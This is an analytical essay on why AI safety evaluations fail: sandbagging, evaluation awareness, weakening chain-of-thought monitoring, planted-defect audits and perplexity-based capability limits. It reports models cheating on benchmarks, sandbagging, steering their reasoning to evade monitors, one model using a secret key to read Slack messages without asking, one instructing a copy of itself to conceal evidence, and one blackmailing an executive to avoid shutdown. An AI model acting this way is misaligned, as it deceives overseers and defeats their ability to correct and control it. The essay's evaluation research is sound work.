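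Suppose a developer's policy required stronger safeguards for any model with a time horizon of more than 40 hours. Sol would fall below the threshold on METR's standard scoring and above it on the other two. The release decision would depend on the choice of scoring convention, which further runs could not settle. The developer would have to treat the threshold as crossed under the rule-out standard, but under the rule "release unless shown dangerous", it could cite the 11.3 hours and release the model.

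METR still judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that it was not far beyond other leading models. That seems reasonable, but OpenAI had supplied the scores, and a trend is least reliable for a model that departs from it. Sol's cheating was also good evidence that it breaks rules, even though the test runs could not establish how capable it was.

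### Faulty tests and weak elicitation

Tests can also mismeasure abilities well within their range. In February 2026, OpenAI advised developers to replace the popular coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified with the newer SWE-Bench Pro, partly because of contamination, meaning models had seen test material in training (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI later audited SWE-Bench Pro and withdrew its recommendation.

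OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit, in which an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher confirmed 200 of these, and human engineers, five to each task, confirmed 249. Overall, OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken. Some tests rejected correct solutions for lacking details that were not in the instructions, while others accepted incomplete work.

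The best score on these tasks had reached 80.3 per cent. If only 70 per cent of the tasks were sound, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have benefited from lax tests, guessed an unstated requirement or found the answer somewhere. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

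Even a sound test can understate what a model can do if the elicitation is weak. To reduce this risk, METR first tries a new model on a small set of tasks to choose suitable scaffolding and fix spurious failures. After the main runs, it checks whether the model's token budget was large enough. These steps remove obvious obstacles, but they can't rule out a better set-up, so the measured ability remains a lower bound.

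Weak elicitation matters most in tests of dangerous ability, where a low score is meant to reassure. Anthropic found that, 18 per cent of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. Its staff had refined the prompts but had not trained the model for the task, so Anthropic acknowledged that the model might have succeeded under other conditions. Anthropic had no confidence in the results of a related test because the elicitation was clearly inadequate.

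Better prompts may not help if the model is deliberately underperforming, known as sandbagging. Anthropic saw no evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 sandbagged in a way that would affect the company's safety decisions. OpenAI found that Astra could sandbag undetected when told to, and Transformer quotes OpenAI as admitting that if Astra tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". These experiments show that Astra can sandbag, but not that it is inclined to. Still, without a reliable way to detect sandbagging, a low score on a test of a dangerous ability is weaker evidence that the model lacks that ability.

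### Losing sight of the reasoning

Developers have relied on the chain of thought to catch both sandbagging and evaluation awareness. On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began releasing Astra, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that Astra was less monitorable than Sol, meaning that an observer could less reliably detect misbehaviour from its reasoning and actions.

The system card attributes most of the decrease to shorter reasoning, which often leaves out the evidence a monitor needs. When Astra reasons for longer, most of the gap with Sol disappears. Astra also needs written reasoning less. According to Transformer, AISI found that Astra could solve maths problems without writing out any steps, including problems that take a human expert about half an hour.

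Astra also has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave its models instructions about their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instructions 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. When told to think about anything but the question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly.

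OpenAI gave several reasons why this was tolerable. Most of the worrying results came from experiments where researchers told Astra to evade monitoring. Astra did not seem able to hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, and monitors that saw only its actions did better than they had with Sol. OpenAI also expected highly destructive actions to be obvious without any reasoning to read. Above all, it argued that Astra was better aligned, so there was less misbehaviour to catch.

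That last argument is weaker than it looks because it relies on alignment tests to compensate for weaker monitoring. Astra often recognises such tests, and monitoring its reasoning is one of the main ways to find out when it does. If a later model mentioned tests less often, its developer could not easily tell whether the model was less suspicious or simply wrote less.

OpenAI's own staff were divided. The Stack quotes Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at the company, who was "deeply worried" by the trend and said that monitoring the chain of thought had "no good substitute now". Astra's architecture uses a technique called looped Transformers. Fortune (2026) reports that outside experts worried less about Astra itself than about rivals extending the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. OpenAI was quite confident that the architecture had not caused Astra's greater control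 over its reasoning. Its chief scientist promised to stop scaling if monitorability fell below a level he did not specify.

### What better evaluations have recovered

Developers can try to make tests more realistic. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the real instructions and tools from its coding product, based scenarios on risky work inside the company, and filtered out simulated messages that looked artificial. It judged that these measures, together with data from pilot use, kept the problem manageable at the model's level of ability. But it did not separately measure how much the added realism helped, and it still described many of the tests as recognisably unrealistic.

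Realistic content may not be enough to make a model treat a test as real use. Li and colleagues used GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, and found that GPT-5.4 often discounted the signs of a test and focused on the underlying work. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro more often treated those signs as decisive. A scenario that one model treats as real use may therefore be recognized as a test by another.

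A more promising method is to build tests from real usage. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks that its employees had given to its coding agent, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had Sol and Astra regenerate it with simulated tools. Sol received 73 flags for serious misbehaviour and Astra received 34. In one of Astra's flagged cases, the task was to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking. Because the tasks were ordinary work, OpenAI could find failures like this without having to anticipate them.

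The simulation was fairly convincing. When OpenAI showed Sol the real record and Astra's simulated one and asked which was the original, Sol chose the simulated one 42.6 per cent of the time; 50 per cent would mean that it could not tell them apart. Yet Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 per cent of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76 per cent in the original traffic. Several models had generated that traffic, so part of the difference may come from the models rather than the simulation.

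A new model tested on replayed conversations might notice that another model wrote its earlier replies. Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to nine of the last messages in real conversations, and the original model's style still affected whether judges thought the conversation was real. Tests built from old tasks also miss whatever customers will do only with the new model, and OpenAI considers the results more useful for internal deployment than for release.

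Neither model received a flag at the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for actions that belong to a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, 54,218 tasks without such a flag put the upper bound at about one such action in 18,000 tasks, assuming that the tasks are independent and resemble real use, and that the monitor would have caught any such action.

Studying a model's internals can reveal things that its behaviour and reasoning do not. In Mythos 5, Anthropic's researchers found signs that the model recognised some reckless or destructive actions as transgressive while carrying them out, which helps distinguish a mistake from a knowing violation. The experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 uncovered some willingness to help with misuse that ordinary tests had missed. But Anthropic says it does not yet understand its models' internal states well enough to make a definitive assessment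 from them alone. Outsiders usually cannot study the internals of commercial models because developers do not share the weights.

Outside evaluators have also found problems that a developer's own tests missed. OpenAI recorded no attacks by Astra in its test with the forbidden target, while AISI recorded 60 in its simulation of a similar situation. The number fell to 2 in 500 when AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, so much of the behaviour depended on how clearly the rules were written.

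When METR evaluated Sol, it received the model's raw chain of thought, a version without some of its safeguards, and information about incidents inside OpenAI. In some of these incidents, the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR would have been unlikely to learn of them from a few weeks of testing. It also concluded that traditional testing before release cannot establish whether models are simply getting better at evading a developer's monitoring, because establishing this requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

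Deeper access also brings restrictions on what evaluators can publish. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on confidential information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

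## How could the limits of evaluation be measured?

METR's warning is a reason for caution, but a developer still has to test its evaluations to learn whether they are good enough for a particular release. The bookkeeping company's engineers began doing this when they planted ten defects and counted how many their suite exposed. Researchers can also measure how well an evaluation predicts misbehaviour, how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test, how many tasks are still too hard for the model, how well a monitor can follow its reasoning, and whether separate evaluators reach the same answer.

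### Planting defects

To measure detection power, one team trains several copies of a model to have a serious defect and leaves others alone. Auditors who don't know which copies are defective then examine all of them. The share of defective copies they identify estimates detection power, and the share of sound copies they wrongly reject estimates the false-alarm rate. Without the sound copies, the auditors would know that every copy was defective and would probably search longer than in an ordinary audit.

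Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, ran a well-known exercise of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden aim: doing whatever reward models, the automated judges that score a model's answers during training, would score highly, even if users would not like it. They first trained the model on invented documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases and to keep its aim secret. The model also exploited biases it had seen only in the documents, so it seemed to have learned the general aim as well as the particular habits.

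Four teams investigated the model without knowing what the researchers had done to it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data all found its hidden aim. They searched the data, prompted the model to elicit odd behaviour, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into recognisable concepts. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, as a customer would, and did not find the aim. This is more encouraging for developers, who have full access to their models, than for outside evaluators, who usually don't. Because every team examined the same defect, the study is weak evidence about how often auditors would find a different one.

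Later studies used AI agents as auditors, which makes it easy to repeat an audit many times. In Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), an agent working alone uncovered the same hidden aim in 13 per cent of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent. *AuditBench* (2026) covered 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a particular country. The agents had more trouble with models that had learned their behaviour from demonstrations than with those that had learned it from documents, so a detection rate depends partly on how the researchers planted the behaviour.

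### How many defects are enough?

Suppose auditors find 9 of 10 planted defects. They may have been lucky, so a cautious developer would ask how low their detection power could be if they had only a 5 per cent chance of doing this well. Auditors with detection power $s$ find at least 9 of 10 defects with probability

$$s^{10} + 10s^9(1-s)$$

This equals 0.05 when $s$ is about 0.61, which is the one-sided 95 per cent lower bound on $s$. If they find 18 of 20, the same method gives a lower bound of about 0.72.

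The developer in the earlier illustration needed a detection power of about 0.62. Finding 9 of 10 defects is not quite enough to show this, but finding 18 of 20 is, although the success rate is 90 per cent in both cases. The bookkeeping suite clearly falls short, because finding 2 of 10 gives an upper bound of only about 0.51.

For catastrophic harms, the number of planted defects needed becomes impractical. When the loss was 4,000 times the benefit, the test had to catch 99.6 per cent of serious defects. To demonstrate that rate with the same confidence, auditors would have to find more than 700 planted defects without missing one, and the defects would have to differ enough to count as separate trials.

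These bounds apply to planted defects, but the developer cares about natural ones. If auditors found natural defects only 80 per cent as often as planted ones, the bound of 0.72 would fall to about 0.57, below the requirement. Finding 18 of 20 planted defects is therefore enough only if auditors find natural defects at least 86 per cent as often, and nobody knows whether they do.

Planted defects may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Researchers usually plant a defect with a deliberate set of training examples, which auditors can search for, whereas a natural defect may come from millions of examples that each look harmless. But Marks and colleagues also trained their model to hide its defect, and many natural defects are not hidden.

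Developers could compare how often auditors find planted defects with how often they find real defects that came to light only after release. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o because it flattered users. A developer could give auditors the flawed version of such a model, but would need auditors, human or AI, who had never heard of the case.

### Comparing forecasts with what happened

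An evaluation should also help a developer predict what a model will do after release. To measure how accurate these predictions are, the developer writes down before release how often it expects each kind of misbehaviour, with a range for each forecast. After release, it calculates how far off the forecasts were and how often the true rate fell inside the range.

Jones and colleagues probably have the best result so far, with most of their forecasts within a factor of ten of the true rate. But they checked those forecasts against simulated deployments, and the true rate is much harder to find out in a real deployment.

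*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines the public records that people use to judge the safety of driverless cars. California made companies report how often the automated system disengaged during road tests. But companies tested different vehicles on different routes, and the reports left out simulations, private roads and some testing in other states. California says the reports are not comparisons between companies. Federal crash reports can be incomplete or unverified, several may describe the same crash, and they do not include the miles driven.

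Lin and colleagues prefer studies that measure how much opportunity there was for something to go wrong. One such study compared crashes over 7.14 million miles of driverless Waymo travel with a benchmark for human drivers. Even that comparison depends on whether the benchmark covers the same roads and conditions, and it relied on mileage data held by Waymo. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend an "evaluation contract" that sets out, before anyone interprets the data, what the records measure, how much use they cover and what comparison they can support.

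An AI developer would face the same difficulties. Suppose the bookkeeping company forecasts two unauthorised payments per million tasks, and its customers then report ten in ten million tasks, or one per million. The forecast appears to be twice the true rate. But if customers notice only a quarter of such payments, the true rate is four per million, twice the forecast. A developer that lowered its next forecast to match the reports would make that forecast less accurate.

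A developer can check its forecasts only for the models it releases. If it releases only models with reassuring forecasts, it will discover some that were unsafe, but it won't learn whether the models it withheld would have been safe. Monitored trials of models it would otherwise withhold could provide some of this missing evidence.

### The behaviour gap

Evaluation awareness makes a test misleading only if the model behaves differently when it recognises the test. The behaviour gap is the difference between how often a model misbehaves in situations it believes are real and in situations it believes are tests.

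*Agentic Misalignment* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that a model behaved very differently depending on whether it concluded that it was being tested. In the scenario, an AI model working for a company learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it concluded that it was a test.

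This does not prove that the belief caused the difference, because whatever made the model suspicious in some runs might also have made it more careful. Researchers can get better evidence by running pairs of scenarios that differ only in how realistic they look, or by suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6. But it is hard to make a scenario more realistic without changing anything else that matters, and suppressing one representation may affect others.

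Small gaps between a model's behaviour in realistic runs and in tests it recognises are hard to detect. If a model never misbehaves in 1,000 realistic runs or in 1,000 recognised tests, the measured gap is zero, but by the rule of three it could still misbehave in up to 0.3 per cent of real uses. If a model recognises every scenario that its developer can build, there are no realistic runs to compare the tests with, so the developer should record the gap as unknown, because recording zero would imply that the developer had measured it.

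### Headroom

A test has headroom as long as it contains enough valid tasks that the model usually fails. The simplest measure of headroom is the share of tasks the model gets wrong after evaluators remove the faulty ones.

Correcting for impossible tasks can greatly reduce a benchmark's estimated headroom. In *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, Buntz (2026) reports that Sol scored 88.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, and 91.9 in a mode that hands parts of the work to other agents. The benchmark therefore appears to have 8 to 11 points of headroom. If 5 per cent of its tasks were impossible, the real figure would be only 3 to 6 points. Terminal-Bench may have few such tasks, but OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro shows that faulty tasks can be common.

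A developer also needs to know how long the headroom will last. Suppose a suite gives reliable measurements up to 16 hours and the newest model has a time horizon of four hours. If time horizons double every four months, the suite will be useful for another eight months. If a harder suite takes a year to build, the developer should have started building it four months ago.

A test suite with headroom can still give an unusable result. METR's standard estimate for Sol was within the suite's reliable range, but cheating undermined it. Buntz reports that METR could still conclude that Sol had not reached the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. A developer can therefore sometimes decide without a precise measurement, if other evidence clearly shows which side of the threshold the model is on.

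### Scoring monitorability

Guan and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a score for monitorability in *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025). They gave a monitor, itself an AI model, the reasoning and actions of another model and asked it to detect a particular behaviour. The score is the share of cases with the behaviour that the monitor flags, multiplied by the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. A monitor that flags 90 per cent of the cases with the behaviour and clears 95 per cent of those without it scores 0.855. One that flags every case scores zero, and one that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25.

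In some tests, the researchers changed the task, for example by adding a hint, and checked whether the monitor could detect that the change had affected the answer. In others, they chose problems that require certain steps and checked whether the monitor could find those steps in the reasoning. They also checked whether the monitor could recognise properties of the finished work, such as a shortcut that fools the grader.

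Guan and colleagues found that most of the models they tested were fairly easy to monitor, though not perfectly. Monitors did better when they could read a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions, and longer reasoning usually helped. Reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not noticeably make models harder to monitor. A smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger model's ability and be easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power.

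Astra later proved harder to monitor than Sol, and the trend may continue. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, OpenAI president Greg Brockman warned that this kind of monitoring may become less effective as models do more computation without writing out their thoughts.

A monitor with a high score can still be impractical when misbehaviour is rare. If only one run in 10,000 involves misbehaviour, the monitor that scored 0.855 would raise more than 500 false alarms for every real case it caught. The score also depends on which monitor the researchers use and which behaviours they know how to produce. Those behaviours, like planted defects, may differ from the misbehaviour that matters.

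### When evaluators disagree

Two teams that evaluate the same system independently can also estimate how many defects they have both missed. Suppose one team finds 12 serious defects and the other finds 10, with 6 on both lists. The first team found 6 of the second team's 10, which suggests that it finds about 60 per cent of all serious defects. The total would then be about 20. The teams have found 16 between them, so about 4 would remain undiscovered. Ecologists use much the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

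This method measures how well the teams find natural defects rather than planted ones. But it assumes that the teams work independently and that all defects are about equally easy to find. If both teams find the easy defects and miss the hard ones, their lists will overlap a lot and they will underestimate how many remain. Knight and Leveson's separately written programs had a similar problem. The method also gives no estimate when both teams find nothing.

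Evaluators have disagreed about real models, as OpenAI and AISI did about Astra's attacks on forbidden targets. Their tests differed, so it's hard to know how much of the disagreement came from the evaluators' methods and how much from the situations they created. They could find out if each team also ran the other's test.

When evaluators share assumptions, their agreement is weak evidence that their measurements are accurate. Two evaluators who both counted Sol's cheating as failure might have reported almost the same time horizon, but they would not have measured Sol's ability any better than METR did.

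### A threshold on confidence

A developer with all these measurements still has to decide whether the evidence is sufficient. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, offer a framework for that decision. They define evaluability as a system's capability to generate, maintain and renew enough evidence for confident decisions about it, and they name six properties that the evidence needs:

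- Observability: people can see the outcomes that matter.
- Attributability: they can tell which outcomes the AI system caused.
- Intervenability: they can change the system, roll it back or switch it off, both to run experiments and to respond to failures.
- Verifiability: an independent party can check the evidence and reproduce the analysis.
- Calibration: claims made with 90 per cent confidence turn out to be right about 90 per cent of the time.
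- Temporal validity: the evidence still applies to the current system and the conditions in which people use it.

A serious weakness in one property limits evaluability even if the others are strong. For example, detailed logs help little if nobody can tell whether the AI system or something else caused the results.

The decision rule is to take an action $D$, such as releasing a model, only if

$$\text{Conf}(D \mid E) > \tau(D)$$

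The left side is the confidence, from 0 to 1, that the evidence $E$ justifies the action. The right side is a threshold that the organisation must set in advance, and it should be higher when a mistake would do more harm. If the confidence is below the threshold, the organisation can collect more evidence, add safeguards or postpone the decision.

Srivastava and Sah illustrate the rule with two hospitals that use the same diagnostic model, which is 94 per cent accurate at both. One hospital introduced the model at random, so it could compare results with and without it. It also records when doctors overrule the model, watches for changes in the model's calibration, and keeps records that outsiders can audit. The other let doctors use the model whenever they liked and has only the accuracy figure. Only the first hospital can justify continuing to use the model, even though the model performs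 equally well at both.

The example shows why a good result is not enough, but it probably overstates the difference between the hospitals. They use the same model, so the second hospital can learn something from the first's evidence. How much it can learn depends on how similar their patients are and whether their doctors use the model in the same way. A small AI company might likewise use evidence from a larger one that runs the same model.

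Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that their confidence score is a "conceptual construct". They do not say how to combine evidence about different risks into one number, and they consider this the most important open question in their theory. Nobody has tested whether organisations that use the framework make better decisions. The bookkeeping company could not use the framework to tell whether a detection power of 0.72 and a monitorability score of 0.855 are good enough together. The framework is more useful for finding reasons to distrust such figures. For instance, a detection rate that only the developer has checked is not verifiable, and one measured before the last round of training may no longer be valid.

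### OpenAI's proposal for a limit

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a different kind of threshold in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers would agree on a limit to how capable their models may become, and not go past it until they can better monitor those models. The limit would be based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before.

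To calculate it, researchers give the model a text and record the probability $p_i$ that it assigned to each token that actually came next. Over $N$ tokens,

$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

and perplexity is $e$ raised to that number. Lower is better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would have a log-perplexity of zero. The table gives the values Pachocki published. The middle column, which assumes that he used natural logarithms, shows the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gave to the correct token.

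| Log-perplexity | Probability given to the correct token | Abilities that Pachocki associates with this level |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 (a recent model) | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected) | About 50% | Unknown |

According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI measured these values on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it had kept out of training. The improvements look small, but each came with abilities that nobody had predicted from the number. Pachocki expects more unexpected abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, and says developers may not be testing for them today. He also expects models at that level to be harder to audit and better at recognising tests. He thinks AI systems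 could begin making rapid discoveries about pre-training as soon as 2027, and that progress on alignment and monitoring probably won't keep up.

He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they would have to achieve before crossing it, such as finding a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. Altman and Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ" and proposed using it alongside other evaluations. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold, and the requirements at the first would focus on monitorability.

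This is close to an evaluability threshold that takes effect at a certain level of capability. It would have two practical advantages. A developer can measure perplexity during pre-training, before staff use the model, whereas most dangerous-capability tests come later. The limit also does not require anyone to guess which dangerous ability will appear next.

### What perplexity misses

Pachocki lists four limitations himself. Developers use different training data and test texts, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. It does not reflect improvements made outside pre-training, such as chain-of-thought reasoning. And nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some of any text is inherently unpredictable. As models approach that minimum, smaller improvements in perplexity will correspond to larger gains in ability, so limits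 set at equal intervals would allow increasingly large jumps in ability.

Models are hard to compare partly because developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a document equally well, but one uses tokens of four bytes on average and the other uses tokens of three. If the first has a log-perplexity of 0.8, the second will have 0.6, because it spreads the same total error over more tokens. thezvi quotes Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, who suggests measuring the error per byte of text instead. Microsoft did compare its MAI-2 Base model directly with the base model of Sol, and its score of 0.819 was similar, but Microsoft uses the same tokens as OpenAI and had OpenAI's permission to use its test text.

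The failure to count later improvements is a more serious problem for a safety limit. thezvi points out that OpenAI's perplexity scores changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Its models improved a great deal in that time, mainly through better post-training and the shift to reasoning models. A developer could therefore stay within a perplexity limit for years while its models became much more dangerous. This is presumably why OpenAI wants to use other evaluations as well, but it has not said which ones or how much weight they would have.

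It is also unclear how closely perplexity tracks ability. thezvi notes that many things improve together in AI, so lower perplexity may not have caused the breakthrough in mathematics at 0.76. Toby Ord, a researcher quoted in the same discussion, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of how the company measured it. thezvi doubts this, but GPT-4o divides text differently from GPT-4, and it isn't clear whether the graph corrects for that. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Google DeepMind researchers say a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

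Much of the proposal is still undecided. Pachocki set no value for the first limit and no date for adopting it. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that he did not specify the monitoring milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. Outsiders cannot check the published scores because they come from OpenAI's private code, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes. The later post left open how to enforce the limits and what governments should do. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details "will matter a lot", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

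The milestone matters more than the exact perplexity value. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that Pachocki wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. If he is right, a demanding milestone could stop development at the limit for a long time, while a vague one would let any developer claim it had already done enough.

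### Who sets the threshold?

Srivastava and Sah divide the work among three groups. Engineers and product teams produce the evidence, auditors or risk specialists verify it, and a board or governance committee sets the threshold. This resembles the division of labour that Jeffrey's view suggested. But if all three groups work for the developer, they share an interest in the launch. If a model could seriously harm outsiders, someone who represents them should have a say in the threshold.

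A company should also specify the confidence level, the types of planted defect and the treatment of unclear results before the audit begins, because small choices can change the result. If the required detection power is 0.62, auditors who find 9 of 10 planted defects narrowly fail at the 95 per cent confidence level but pass at the 90 per cent level, where the lower bound rises to about 0.66. A company that chose its confidence level after seeing the results could therefore approve the model without changing the official threshold.

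An evaluability threshold also needs a rule for cases where evaluators cannot get a reliable measurement, as happened with Sol's time horizon. Without such a rule, a developer might treat the requirement as not applicable, and the threshold would be easiest to meet when evaluation had failed most completely. It makes more sense to count an unreliable measurement as a failure to meet the threshold unless other evidence settles the same question.

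### Between measurements

Even good evidence becomes less useful as models, users and tools change. Srivastava and Sah illustrate this with a simple formula in which confidence declines at a steady rate $\lambda$:

$$\text{Conf}(t) \approx \text{Conf}_0 \, e^{-\lambda (t-t_0)}$$

Suppose a developer starts with a confidence of 0.95 and needs at least 0.80. If confidence declines by about 1 per cent a month, the evidence remains sufficient for about 17 months, but if it declines by 5 per cent, for less than three and a half months. Srivastava and Sah suggest that a simple system in a stable setting might go for years without a new assessment, while an AI agent in a changing market might need one within weeks.

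They stress that the formula is only an illustration and that real evidence often loses its value suddenly. The bookkeeping agent might behave the same for months and then become much riskier on the day a customer connects it to a new bank. A developer should therefore repeat its evaluations on a schedule and also after events such as further training, a new tool, a new group of users or an incident the evaluators had not predicted. If the developer misses a deadline, permission to use the system should lapse automatically. Otherwise, the developer could keep a favourable result in force by never repeating the test.

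Timing is harder for a limit on training. A developer can check perplexity repeatedly during a training run, but may not be able to measure monitorability until the model has learned to reason in post-training. The developer could therefore cross the capability limit before knowing whether it has met the condition for doing so. To avoid this, it could stop some distance before the limit, put a copy of the model through post-training and measure how easy that copy is to monitor.

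### When the score becomes the goal

Once a release depends on a score, a developer has a reason to improve the score by whatever means is cheapest. People often call this Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. All six measures are vulnerable to it, even if nobody sets out to cheat:

| Measure | Cheap way to improve the score | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|
| Detection power | Plant defects that the auditors already know how to find | An outside group chooses the defects and keeps them secret |
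| Predictive accuracy | Forecast very wide ranges, or record fewer incidents | Penalise vague forecasts and audit a sample of the logs |
| Behaviour gap | Train the model not to mention tests | Examine the model's activations as well as its words |
| Headroom | Keep impossible tasks in the suite | Have people solve every task first |
| Monitorability | Train the model to write reasoning that satisfies the monitor | Keep the monitor out of training and test with a different one |
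| Agreement | Choose evaluators who use the same methods | Let evaluators design some of their own tests |

Researchers have observed the monitorability problem. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model during training when a monitor detected plans to cheat in its reasoning. After enough of this training, the model still cheated often but no longer wrote about its plans. The monitor detected less evidence of cheating, so anyone relying only on its reports would have thought the training had worked.

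Srivastava and Sah say their framework does not deal with manipulated evidence, which they call a serious gap. They mention remedies from financial auditing, including protected data channels, independent cross-checks, penalties for false reports, and verifiers with no stake in keeping the system running. Nobody has yet worked out how to adapt these to AI.

A limit on perplexity would give a developer close to the threshold a reason to seek a higher score. Pachocki argues that perplexity has held up over time as a measure that many research teams have tried hard to improve their scores on, but those teams were all trying to lower it. A developer could raise its score by testing its model on unfamiliar text or by moving some of its training from pre-training to later stages. The model would be just as capable, and the developer would not yet have to show that it could be monitored.

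## What have developers done when their tests were inconclusive?

Developers have had to act on inconclusive test results since at least 2019, without an evaluability threshold for deciding when to wait. They have usually released the model, often with extra safeguards, but have held a few back for days or months.

### GPT-2 and the first Claude

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text in a convincing style. The company did not know whether people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam or impersonations, and had no test that could settle the question. It released a version about a twelfth of the size and withheld the full model, citing the risk of malicious use. OpenAI called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

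OpenAI published larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August, and the full model in November. By then, outside researchers had found that readers considered its text credible and that extremists could adapt the model to their purposes. OpenAI reported that software could detect the full model's output about 95 per cent of the time, and that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two computer science graduates had already published their own copy of the full-sized model in August.

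Nobody can recall published weights, so waiting makes the most sense for releases like this one. But the absence of misuse was weak evidence about the full model, because the smaller versions may have been too weak to be worth misusing.

In 2022, just before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Anthropic held back its first version of Claude. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told the Council on Foreign Relations that the delay lasted roughly six months, and that the company was unsure of the model's safety properties and of whether it wanted to start a race. ChatGPT started the race anyway, and Amodei thinks the delay had real commercial consequences. Because he gave two reasons, it is hard to tell whether Anthropic would have delayed the model over safety doubts alone.

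### Release under stronger safeguards

In February 2025, shortly before the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that the model might help people make biological weapons. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays reporting by Bloomberg, says that he told them to take the time they needed to test it rigorously, although rivals were preparing their own models and he was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at over $61 billion. After a delay of almost a week, which Amodei called "painful", the team concluded that the model was less powerful than it had feared, and Anthropic released it.

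Three months later, Anthropic could not settle the same question by testing a larger model, Claude Opus 4. In one trial, people who used the model wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored about 2.5 times as high as plans written with only the internet. Anthropic could neither confirm nor rule out that the model had crossed its capability threshold. On 22 May 2025, it released Opus 4 under stronger safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) and described this as a precaution. The safeguards included filters against weapons advice and tighter security to prevent theft of the weights. On the same day, it released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 without them, because it could still rule out the danger for that model. Anthropic continued to use ASL-3 for later models, including Opus 4.6 in 2026.

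OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run code for users. The company had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the agent as having "High" biological capability under its safety policy and released it with the safeguards required at that level. OpenAI said this was a precaution, and it treated its next major model, GPT-5, the same way.

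In February 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex was good enough at hacking to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity. It again treated the model as if it had reached that level, and released it with extra monitoring and a program that gave vetted security professionals fuller access. About seven months later, OpenAI had a model at the next level above "High".

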